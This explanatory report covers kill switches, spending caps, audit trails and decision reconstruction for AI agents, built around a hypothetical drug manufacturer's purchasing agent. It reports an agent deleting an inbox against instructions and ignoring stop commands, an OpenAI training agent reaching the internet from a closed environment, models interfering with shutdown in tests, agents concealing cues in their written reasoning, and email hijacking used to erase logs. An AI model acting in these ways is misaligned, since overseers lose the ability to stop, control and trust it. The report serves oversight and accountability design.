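In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox without asking. She sent it repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

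Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which software shortens a context that has grown too long. Her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. She had earlier tried the agent on a much smaller inbox. This is Yue's own account, and she called the incident a "rookie mistake", but it illustrates a general weakness of stop commands sent by chat. The model processes such a command as more text, and the loop may not deliver it until the current action has finished. Ending the program on the host computer worked because it did not depend on the model.

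Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that in September 2026 an agent in a closed training environment at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

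Ten days before the incident, Axios had described a new OpenAI procedure that requires staff to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule is sensible because staff who are still unsure must stop the activity instead of investigating for longer. If the rule applied to this training run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI's monitoring was fast enough to satisfy most firms, so the manufacturer should test the stop as well as the alert. It could regularly start a simulated order, use the switch and measure how long the last process takes to end.

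In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### How a spending cap limits the cost of a slow stop

The damage from a faulty agent grows until somebody stops it. Suppose the purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and orders €45,000 of lactose every five seconds. If the manufacturer limits each order to €50,000 but has no cumulative limit, every order passes. After ten minutes, the agent will have placed 120 orders worth a total of €5.4 million.

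Suppose the purchasing system also has a cap of €200,000 a day across all suppliers. It accepts four orders, together worth €180,000, and rejects the fifth because it would take the total to €225,000. The agent reaches this point within about 20 seconds, before most people could have read an alert.

| Time until the stop | Orders attempted | Total without a daily cap | Total with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
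| 1 minute | 12 | €540,000 | €180,000 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | €5.4 million | €180,000 |
| 45 minutes, as at Knight | 540 | €24.3 million | €180,000 |
| 2.5 hours, as at OpenAI | 1,800 | €81 million | €180,000 |

These figures are the values of the orders, and the manufacturer's loss would be smaller if suppliers agreed to cancel or if it could use the lactose later. The cap limits how much the agent can spend in a day, regardless of how quickly anyone reacts. Knight's $2 million account limit might have had the same effect if Knight had connected it to the router.

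The cap renews at midnight, so an agent that nobody stops can spend another €180,000 the next day. To prevent this, the manufacturer could suspend the agent's purchasing account whenever the agent reaches the cap and restore it only after a buyer has looked at the orders. The repeated execution throttle in RTS 6 works similarly.

A spending cap does not prevent an agent from sending misleading emails or deleting files. The manufacturer can limit how many emails the agent sends and how many files it deletes, but one email to the wrong person may be enough to cause harm. For such actions, the manufacturer needs both the delays described above and a fast way to stop the agent.

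### Stopping an agent that another company runs

When a firm rents a complete agent, the seller may control the only switch. ESMA expects a trading firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or "intervention". Not needing the supplier's intervention matters because a supplier may be willing to stop an agent but have nobody available to do it at 3 am. The manufacturer has the same reason to want this term in its contract.

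The manufacturer can also build a kill switch into its own systems. If a rented agent places orders through the manufacturer's purchasing system, the manufacturer can disable the agent's account there. It cannot stop sub-agents on the seller's computers or recall emails that the seller's server has queued, so it still needs the contract to cover those.

Sellers do not always document how to stop their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four could run autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

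The researchers did not test the products, so some agents may have a stop that isn't documented, and some of the documented stops may not work. Sellers may also have added controls since the research was done. Platforms that can only stop every agent at once are a concern even if their switches work, because a firm may hesitate to halt 50 agents when only one is misbehaving. RTS 6 avoids this problem by requiring that a firm can cancel any subset of its orders. Before buying, the manufacturer should ask the seller to demonstrate stopping one agent in the middle of a task.

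### Switches above the firm

Some harms involve many firms at once, and no single firm's switch can stop them. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) considers how many trading agents could respond to the same event by selling together, which could deepen a fall in prices. She asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raises this as a question to explore in simulations and does not propose a rule. She notes that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

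A market-wide halt would interrupt the shared reaction and give people time to find its cause. It would also stop pension funds and companies with ordinary reasons to trade, leaving them with positions they wanted to sell. Traders who expected a halt might rush to sell before it began, which would speed up the fall. Stopping only the AI agents would harm other traders less, but it would be harder. EU firms must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but the authorities would also need to know which algorithms relied on a language model. Agents could meanwhile keep trading in other countries.

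In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton proposes a kill switch in the payment system. Payments pass through a small number of card networks, banks and messaging systems, which already block transactions to enforce sanctions. If agents had to use registered accounts, these companies could cap an agent's spending or cut off its access to payments. They could restore access if the danger proved smaller than they had feared.

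An agent could try to avoid the switch by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most goods and services still require ordinary money, so authorities could watch the exchanges where agents convert between the two. He has less to say about how to tell an agent's payments from a person's. In one of his examples, a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. That purchase would probably look like any other grocery order to a card network.

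Cutting off payments would also come late for the manufacturer. Its suppliers deliver lactose first and invoice afterwards, so an agent without access to money could still commit the firm to millions of euros in orders. An agent could also delete production records or send false information to a supplier without paying anyone.

US politicians have proposed switches for the AI models themselves. Stan describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave control of the switch to the companies. A senator blocked the Senate bill in September. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Some experts doubt that this is practical, because large models run in many data centres and their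 developers may not control all of them.

If such a switch did work, it could halt many agents at once. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A government order against one of these could stop the manufacturer's agent halfway through a purchase, even though the agent itself had done nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not choose the timing, so its staff should be able to find and settle unfinished work without the agent.

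## Recording what an agent did and who authorised it

Staff who stop an agent halfway through a purchase need to know what it has already done, and an inspector may need to know a year later. The firm needs records that other software made at the time, because the agent's context may be gone by then and its own account could be false. The medicine rules have the most detail on how to make such records, while the trading rules are better for identifying who or what made a decision.

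### What Part 11 requires

Section 11.10(e) of FDA's *21 CFR Part 11* (2024) requires firms to use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" for the electronic records that the regulation covers. The trail must log when "operator entries and actions" create, change or delete a record, without relying on the operator to do it. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and FDA must be able to review and copy it.

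Suppose the manufacturer's agent drafts a deviation report that gives a storeroom's highest temperature as 27°C. It then finds a second temperature log and changes the figure to 29°C. The document store must keep both values and the time each was entered, and it should not depend on the agent to do so. An agent can "edit" a report by deleting the file and creating a new one with the same name, so the store has to save the old version whichever tool call the agent uses.

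The phrase "operator entries" implies a person at a keyboard, so a firm could argue that changes made by software need no audit trail. Without one, nobody could reconstruct a report that an agent wrote. FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity supports a broader reading, since it describes an audit trail as a means of reconstructing the creation, modification or deletion of a record. The manufacturer should treat the agent as an operator and give it its own account. If the agent shares a buyer's login, the audit trail will record the agent's actions as the buyer's.

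More seriously, the clause covers actions that change a record but not those that only read one. If the agent had never opened the second temperature log, the audit trail would show a report of 27°C and nothing to explain the error. The manufacturer therefore needs to log what the agent reads as well as what it writes.

Part 11 also requires a revision history of system documents. An agent's closest equivalent to these documents is the instructions in its context, so the manufacturer should keep every version of those instructions, with the dates each was in use.

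### Annex 11 and ALCOA

The EU text now in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), is less strict than Part 11 about whether a system needs an audit trail. Under it, manufacturers should use a risk assessment when considering whether to include a trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. But Annex 11 goes further than Part 11's audit-trail clause by calling for a documented reason for each change or deletion and regular review of the trail.

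An agent can easily give a reason for every change, but the log should label the reason as the agent's claim and point to what the agent had just read, such as the second temperature log. Regular review is harder, because an agent that makes 400 tool calls a day produces about 8,000 log entries in a month of 20 working days, and nobody will read them all. Software could pick out the most important entries, such as deletions, blocked calls and changes to a report after its approval.

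The 2025 draft revision of Annex 11 would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. The trail would also have to cover the creation of data, as *Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?* explains. This matters for an agent that mostly writes new text. Part 11 already requires the manufacturer to record data creation for deviation reports.

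Inspectors often sum up data integrity with the acronym ALCOA, which means that records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The European Commission's *EU Draft Annex 11* refers to a longer version, ALCOA+, which adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

An agent makes several of these harder to achieve. An account name does not make an action attributable if three sub-agents and two versions of the model have used the same account. A summary the agent writes at the end of a task is not contemporaneous, even if it is correct. The original record of a temperature reading is the value the sensor system returned, not the model's paraphrase. A log can also accurately record an output that is wrong, so someone still has to compare the agent's report with the readings.

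Annex 11 requires an audit trail that staff can convert into a generally intelligible form, but the context behind one order may run to dozens of pages of machine-formatted text. The manufacturer should keep the full text and also build a readable view that links each line to the original entry.

### How trading records identify the decision-maker

Under RTS 22, the EU standard on transaction reports, an investment firm must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision for each trade and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Each algorithm has an identifier that is unique to its set of code or trading strategy. The firm must use this identifier consistently and can never give it to another algorithm.

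The manufacturer could give its agent a similar code, but the code should change whenever the model, instructions or tools change. If the agent kept the code "PURCH" through six changes of model, the records would identify an account but not what had made the decision. "PURCH 1.7" could stand for one combination of model version, instructions and tool list.

When a person and an algorithm both take part in a trade, RTS 22 requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set in advance. That gives regulators one clear answer but hides how the two worked together. If the agent chooses a quantity and a buyer approves it, the manufacturer should record both the choice and the approval. Ren and colleagues point out that even the best order records still show what an agent ordered but no longer show why.

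Trading firms must also synchronise their clocks. EU rules allow high-frequency traders a difference of at most 100 microseconds from universal time, and most other electronic traders a millisecond. US brokers are generally allowed 50 milliseconds. A buyer of lactose doesn't need such precision, but its systems' clocks have to agree with one another. Suppose a supplier's quote arrives at 08:26:40 by the mail server's clock and the agent places its order 22 seconds later. If the purchasing system's clock is 40 seconds slow, the system will record the order at 08:26:22. An investigator would see an order placed 18 seconds before the quote arrived and might conclude that the agent had invented the price.

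### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 applies to a whole AI system rather than a particular record or order. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Guda and colleagues write that the logs are for tracing how the system works to a degree that suits its purpose, identifying situations in which it presents a risk, and helping the provider and the deployer monitor it. The provider must build this capability, and a separate article requires the deployer to keep the logs.

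Article 12 lists the events that a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the minimum includes the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. An agent that screens job applicants will need automatic logs once the high-risk rules apply, but its provider will have to work out what to put in them. Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a format for agents' records. The manufacturer's agent is not high-risk, so Article 12 does not apply to it.

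### The ten signals

Ren and colleagues offer a more specific list of ten signals that a reviewer might need to reconstruct a trading agent's decision. They also examined published studies of such agents to see which of these signals the studies record. The table lists the signals from most to least commonly recorded, with equivalents for the manufacturer's agent.

| Signal | Example for the manufacturer's agent |
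|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Its statement that stock is low and Supplier A has the best price |
| Time-stamped inputs | The stock level and the emailed price, with the time each arrived |
| Model version and configuration | The model, instructions, tools and settings in use |
| Messages between agents | Temperature readings that one sub-agent passes to another |
| Evaluation over time | How often past orders matched what the factory needed |
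| State and memory | A note that a supplier delivers late, and which orders it affected |
| Order linked to intent | The stock plan and the permission behind the order |
| Human intervention | A buyer's approval, change or refusal |
| External records | The supplier's confirmation |
| Identical-input replay | The result of rerunning the decision from the same context |

Only a few studies record any one of the last four. Ren and colleagues consider five signals essential for reconstructing a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the model version and configuration, the link from order to intent, and human intervention. No study records more than three of these five. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so the counts are provisional. Academic experiments also have less need than businesses to record approvals or invoices.

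The pattern is still a useful warning, because a firm is likely to collect the same signals first. Any logging software can save the model's reasoning, because it is part of the model's reply. The supplier's confirmation may be in a buyer's mailbox and the delivery receipt in a warehouse database, so somebody has to connect them to the order.

Ren and colleagues would make these connections explicit with typed links between records. A saved note might be "derived from" an email, and an order might "use" the note. If the email turns out to be false, staff can follow the links to every order that relied on it. Each link also has a label showing whether software observed the connection, the agent declared it or someone inferred it later. An observed link can prove that the software put the note into the agent's context, but not that the note influenced the order.

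### Keeping the agent away from its own log

Some agents have a tool for writing log entries. The log contains whatever the model writes, so it may omit a failed call or misdescribe an order. If the agent can also edit old entries, an attacker who takes control of it through an email can tell it to remove the evidence. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. They rank confirmation from an outside party highest as evidence and the agent's own account lowest, below internal logs.

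The gateway that carries the manufacturer's tool calls is a better place to write the log. It can add one entry before passing on a call and another when the result comes back. The agent's account should have no permission to write to the log store, and the store should accept only additions. The people who run the agent should not be able to edit the log either.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose records that are tamper-evident, which means that any later alteration leaves a trace. A common way to achieve this is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. The hash of each log entry is calculated from the entry and the previous hash together:

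hash of entry 5 = H(entry 5 + hash of entry 4)

If somebody later changes "12,000 kg" to "1,200 kg" in entry 5, its hash no longer matches. Recalculating that hash only moves the mismatch to entry 6. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every hash from entry 5 onwards, so the manufacturer should send the latest hash each evening to a person or company outside the team that runs the log. The chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, and it has no record of tool calls that bypassed the gateway.

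Ojewale and colleagues also want approvals and exceptions recorded in the same trail as technical events. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank must find out which model version and instructions were in use, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. This information is often spread across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. The manufacturer should therefore log an increase in the agent's spending limit and the name of the person who approved it alongside the orders that followed.

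### Logging standards

Many firms already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for data about running programs. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and other details. A lactose order might produce one span for the whole task and, inside it, a span for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these details standard names so that products from different companies can exchange them. The conventions were still in development in 2026 and could change.

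Engineers designed these tools to find faults, so their usual settings can be wrong for an audit trail. Firms often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. One run in ten may be enough to show why an agent is slow, but an inspector who asks about a particular order needs the record of that order. Under the conventions, software also leaves out the text of prompts and replies unless the firm chooses to record it. When too much data arrives at once, monitoring software may drop some of it while the agent keeps running.

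Ren and colleagues add that the conventions have no fields for finance-specific information, such as the intent behind an order. They also cite research on how hard it is to find the cause of a failure. In tests on failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

The manufacturer can use OpenTelemetry's names and identifiers and add its own fields for the purchase order number and the permission behind the order. It should send the audit trail to separate storage that records every event rather than a sample, and the gateway should refuse a tool call if it can't write the log entry first.

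### Guda and colleagues' identity checks

Guda and colleagues learned some of these lessons from using their agents daily to check credit applicants' identities. The earlier process, a mixture of automated rules and manual review, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. In the new system, one agent coordinated four sub-agents that, in a fixed order, verified identity documents, retrieved credit bureau data, checked which bank-transfer policies applied and determined whether the applicant needed extra verification. About four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers, who finished within a week.

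At first the system logged every tool call without the applicant's case number, so auditors could not trace a rejected application back to the document searches and policy checks that had led to the rejection. The team then added the case number to every tool call, which let internal auditors reconstruct the whole series of calls from that number alone. The fix was expensive because the team had to change and retest every tool. A firm that is still building its agent can avoid this cost by choosing an identifier before it writes the tools.

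The paper turns the team's experience into five control requirements:

1. Every action in a case carries the same case number.
2. The agent can use only the tools that its job allows.
3. Decisions rely on the currently approved version of each policy.
4. The model receives only selected fields, with personal data removed, and never a raw document.
5. A reviewer can reconstruct the tools, policies, redactions and factors behind a decision from the case number alone.

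In the paper's design, software checks the evidence before a decision takes effect. Each log entry has a sequence number, so a case with entries 1, 2, 3 and 5 is visibly missing entry 4. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person. The manufacturer could likewise have the purchasing system hold any order whose record is incomplete.

Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes this check exactly when it meets all five requirements. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the gateway and that nobody can alter the log. A single script that calls a tool directly would break the first assumption. Even a complete record can describe a wrong decision. The results from daily use are self-reported because the institution's audit records are confidential.

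The unjustified permissions on the agents' service accounts were a compliance problem even though nobody had misused them. Guda and colleagues argue that a regulated firm must be able to show that its agent did not exceed its authority and that it could not have done so. A log of actions cannot prove the second point, so the firm also needs a record of the agent's permissions on the day in question.

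In another failure, the agent kept applying an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had signed off the new document yet. Internal auditors found the error before the system's own monitoring did. As part of the remedy, each case record now includes which version of the policy the agent retrieved and when.

Such a log omits some effects. About one in nine applicants could not use the automated process because the firm required two working contact channels and they had only one. They were excluded before the process began, so a reviewer who looked only at completed cases would not see them.

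### Why an agent cannot sign

Under Part 11, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The firm must link the signature to the record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

FDA defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature. Each signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the firm has verified. The firm must also have written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their signatures. An agent has no handwritten signature for an electronic one to replace, and it cannot be held accountable for a false report.

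Under §11.200, only the genuine owner may use a signature based on a password, and controls must prevent anyone else from using it without the collaboration of at least two people. An agent that holds a manager's password breaks both requirements, so the manager cannot authorise it to sign for them in this way, even though the definition of an electronic signature includes symbols an individual has "authorized".

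The agent can still appear in the audit trail as the account that drafted a deviation report. The quality manager then signs for review or approval. Signing for authorship would be misleading if the manager wrote none of the report. If the agent changes even one sentence after the manager signs, the signature should not apply to the new version.

### Authorising an agent in advance

Nobody approves the manufacturer's routine lactose orders one at a time, so someone has to authorise them in advance. The head of purchasing could sign a mandate that lets the agent buy lactose from approved suppliers, up to €50,000 per order, until the end of the year. Each order would then include the mandate's number.

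Without such a link, outsiders find it hard to tell what an agent may do. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked other companies' agents, saying it is hard to know which activity the customer authorised. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials. Its chief executive says an agent could use them to identify the verified person who authorised it to do particular things within set limits.

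For a larger order, the manufacturer may want an authorisation that works only once. Ren and colleagues describe a trading design in which the agent can only propose a trade. A conventional program checks the agent's identity, its mandate, the policy version and any approvals, then issues a token valid only for that exact trade. In tests with 36 unauthorised requests, an agent with direct access accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. The token design accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate requests. These are small tests of the mechanism, but the idea fits purchasing well. If a buyer approved 12,000 kilograms and the agent then asked for 15,000, the token would not match.

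### What an approval is worth

A signature shows that someone approved a document, but not that they read it. Part 11 makes fast approval easy. When a person signs several records in one continuous session, only the first signature needs both an identification code and a password. Later ones need only one of the two. This is convenient for a supervisor signing ten pages of a batch record, but it also lets a reviewer approve 240 deviation reports in two hours, or 30 seconds each, by typing a password for each one. Reading them carefully, at ten minutes each, would take 40 hours.

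Tests with planted errors can show how reliable the manufacturer's approvals are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those drafts. They will stop 12 and approve the other eight, so review reduces the error rate from 2% to about 0.8%. If reviewers had more time and caught 90%, they would approve only two bad drafts.

The log can provide some evidence between these tests. It should record the exact version the reviewer saw, how long it was open, which source documents the reviewer opened and what the reviewer changed. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the time to approval and the share of decisions that people override. These figures are easy to misread. A reviewer can leave a file open over lunch, and a low override rate may mean either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. An approval after eight seconds with no source document open is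 much clearer evidence of inattention.

The manufacturer's reviewers would be more effective if they had fewer things to approve. Fixed checks can handle routine orders, which leaves buyers time for those above €40,000. People who review one item at a time will still miss some errors, such as the misclassified deviations in the Pharmaceutical Online case, so the log also needs to support comparisons across months and sites.

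### A complete record of one order

The table shows an invented record of a purchase of 12,000 kilograms of lactose. Times are universal time on 14 October 2026 unless the entry gives another date.

| Part of the record | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | P-1014, carried on every tool call | Gateway |
| Authorisation | Mandate M-14, signed by the head of purchasing on 1 September: lactose from approved suppliers, up to €50,000 per order | Quality system |
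| Agent | PURCH 1.7: model version, instructions 12, tool list 4, sampling settings | Gateway |
| Permissions | Read stock and supplier data, email approved suppliers, place orders | Access system |
| 07:02:11, stock | 2,840 kg in stock; the plan calls for 12,000 kg more | Stock system |
| 07:02:19, suppliers | Approved list, version 41: Suppliers A, B and C | Quality system |
| 07:02:20, memory | Note 112: "Supplier B delivers late". A buyer approved the note on 3 June | Memory store |
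| 07:03:05, email | Price request to Supplier A; left at 07:13:05 after a ten-minute hold | Mail server |
| 08:26:40, reply | €3.00 per kilogram, 12,000 kg available | Mail server |
| 08:27:02, stated reason | "Stock is low and Supplier A can deliver this week" | The agent (unverified) |
| 08:27:02, order request | 12,000 kg from Supplier A for €36,000 | Gateway |
| 08:27:02, checks | Supplier, price, value, volume and stock plan all pass | Purchasing system |
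| Human approval | Not required below €40,000 | Purchasing system |
| 09:00:00, order | Purchase order 88213 goes to Supplier A | Purchasing system |
| 09:41:17, confirmation | Supplier A accepts the order at €3.00 per kilogram | Supplier A |
| 19 October, delivery | 11,500 kg arrive, lot L-5518; 500 kg still due | Warehouse |
| 21 October, replay | 18 of 20 reruns from the saved context produce the same order | Test system |

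Each entry should point to a stored copy of the full email, context or tool result. A hash can show that a copy has not changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. The short delivery appears as a new entry, and the original order for 12,000 kilograms stays unchanged. The lot number connects the order to every batch of tablets that contains this lactose, so investigators can trace a faulty batch back to the purchase.

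The stated reason is the only part of the record that relies on the agent's own account, as in the sample trading record that Ren and colleagues constructed. The manufacturer can record the name of the model version it requested, but it has to trust that the provider hasn't changed anything behind that name.

The record also shows that the agent never asked Supplier C for a price. Note 112 might explain why it avoided Supplier B, but the stated reason does not explain why it ignored Supplier C.

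## Explaining a decision from the records

The record of the October order does not show why the agent never asked Supplier C for a price. An inspector, an internal auditor or Supplier C might want to know. The manufacturer could ask the agent, but the model has no information about that morning beyond what the software saved, so it would write a plausible account from the same log everyone else reads. The manufacturer has to find the answer in its records and check any explanation from the agent against them.

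Some questions concern a pattern rather than a single decision. Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario in which a health system finds delays in following up abnormal test results, often after visits for which an AI assistant had drafted the notes. Investigators would need records from many visits to learn which version and settings produced each draft and how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged.

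### Why a complete log is not an explanation

Suppose the agent picks the code for the wrong grade of lactose at step 3 of a task, and the next nine steps handle that code correctly. The log records every action as successful, and nobody notices a problem until the wrong powder arrives. To explain why the agent ordered it, an investigator has to trace the error back to step 3.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, simulated 216 runs with faults of this kind and 96 without. In each faulty run, one step selected a valid reference to the wrong record, later steps used it correctly, and a final check found that the wrong record had changed. Zhu and Pu then asked five leading models where the fault began. With full records, the models named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When the records were cut down to fields that fit the general conventions of OpenTelemetry,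 a monitoring standard, the models could still tell almost perfectly that a run had failed, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases.

The shortened records lacked the content of the decisions. When Zhu and Pu removed only the entries showing which reference a step had selected, every model scored zero. The researchers had designed all the faults to depend on that information, so other faults may be easier to find without it. A firm that keeps the usual monitoring settings, which leave out the text of prompts and replies, may still have the same gap in its records.

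Sometimes the evidence fits more than one cause. Zhu and Pu included pairs of runs whose visible records were identical but whose faults began at different steps, so the only correct answer was that the origin could not be determined from the records. Even when told to check the evidence first, two of the five models named a single origin every time. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should expect some confident answers that the records don't support.

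### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm can often save this text, but it may not show an auditor what drove the decision. Researchers test this by planting a hint that favours one answer and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments of this type, including one by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Ren and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment, by AlMarri and colleagues, in which models classified financial data. The inputs the models said mattered did not match those that had driven their answers.

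*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites work from 2025 that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. Choosing between two lactose suppliers is probably too easy to require written reasoning, so the finding probably doesn't apply here.

An agent gets most of its information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that matters. The researchers gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's views. They put the same cue, word for word, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

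The answers followed the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how it arrived. When they followed a cue from the user, all 15 models were more likely to admit in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer than when they followed a cue that arrived another way. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged what counted as an admission. A second judge found more admissions overall but the same main pattern.

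Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often an answer followed the cue without disclosing it. The gap in this rate between cues in tool results and cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues from the user less often.

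These were questions of opinion, so the result may not carry over exactly to purchasing. But the purchasing agent receives its emails, stock levels and saved notes through software, and admissions were rarest for information that arrived that way. The manufacturer should still save the reasoning, because an investigator can use any mention of a particular note to decide where to look. If the reasoning doesn't mention a note, the investigator cannot conclude that the note had no effect.

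*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which replaces one step of the written reasoning with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point and checks whether the answer changes. If the step is changed to "Supplier A is too expensive" and the agent still orders from Supplier A, that step was probably not driving the decision.

### Tracing a failure to one step

When several agents work together, an investigator may need to find both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Ren and colleagues report accuracy of 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, citing *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems and defined the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

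The two figures came from different methods. GPT-4o found the agent most often when it read the whole log at once, and the step most often when it read one entry at a time. The 14.2% was barely better than random guessing, which would have found the step about 12% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

The task was hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), some researchers argue that the question often has no single right answer. For example, if one agent misreads a price and another fails to check it, correcting either mistake would prevent the bad order.

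Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same collection. The models found the agent in 57% to 82% of cases. They found the step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which averaged 29.

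Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, improved the results by mapping which earlier results each step had used, then tracing suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. At best, their system found the agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. On a newer collection it found the step in up to 80.3% of cases, but that collection is easier, since the same model scored 69.7% when simply given the whole log.

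The map is the useful part for the manufacturer. Deng and colleagues had a model infer many of the connections from the text of the log. If the gateway records those connections as they happen, the investigator has to guess less.

Even at 80% accuracy, one explanation in five would identify the wrong step, so a model can suggest where to look but shouldn't write the final finding. Ren and colleagues propose an auditing model that has read-only access to the records, comes from a different model family than the agent it audits, and cites a record for every finding. A person then checks the cited records and signs. The manufacturer could test such a system by planting known faults and counting the affected orders it finds and the sound ones it wrongly flags.

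### A ranking of evidence

Ren and colleagues rank five kinds of evidence, from the agent's own account, which is the weakest, to outside confirmation, which is the strongest. The table lists them in that order.

| Evidence | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "Supplier A can deliver this week" |
| Internal records | The gateway's log of what the agent read and ordered |
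| Repeating the decision, or testing it under altered conditions | Reruns from the saved context |
| Inspection of the model | Measurements of activity inside the model |
| Confirmation from outside | The supplier's copy of the order |

The ranking depends on where the evidence came from, how well it supports the claim and whether anyone could have altered it. Ren and colleagues conclude that a firm should never approve a stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own account.

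A higher rank does not make evidence more relevant. The supplier's confirmation is excellent proof that the manufacturer ordered 12,000 kilograms, but the supplier does not know why. To explain the order, a deployer's best available evidence is usually reruns, because inspection requires access to the model's internals. When Zheng and colleagues inspected one small open model, simple internal measurements located the failing step in 48% of short runs, compared with at most 14% for the model's own written answers.

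Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Two of the closest studies recorded the agent's inputs, its reasoning and the link from each order to its purpose, but not the model version or any human approval. An auditor could have read the agent's stated reasons for a trade, but not established which model gave them or who had allowed the trade.

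### The duty to give true reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Guda and colleagues quote the requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The 2026 amendments to Regulation B left this requirement unchanged.

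Suppose one agent reads an applicant's bank statements and reports that her income is irregular. A second turns this report and her credit history into a risk score of 71, and a third refuses the loan because the score is above 65. A notice that gives "insufficient income" as the reason is false, because the first agent flagged the irregularity of her income, not the amount. Guda and colleagues argue that a score isn't enough either, unless the lender can trace it to a defined process and specific factors.

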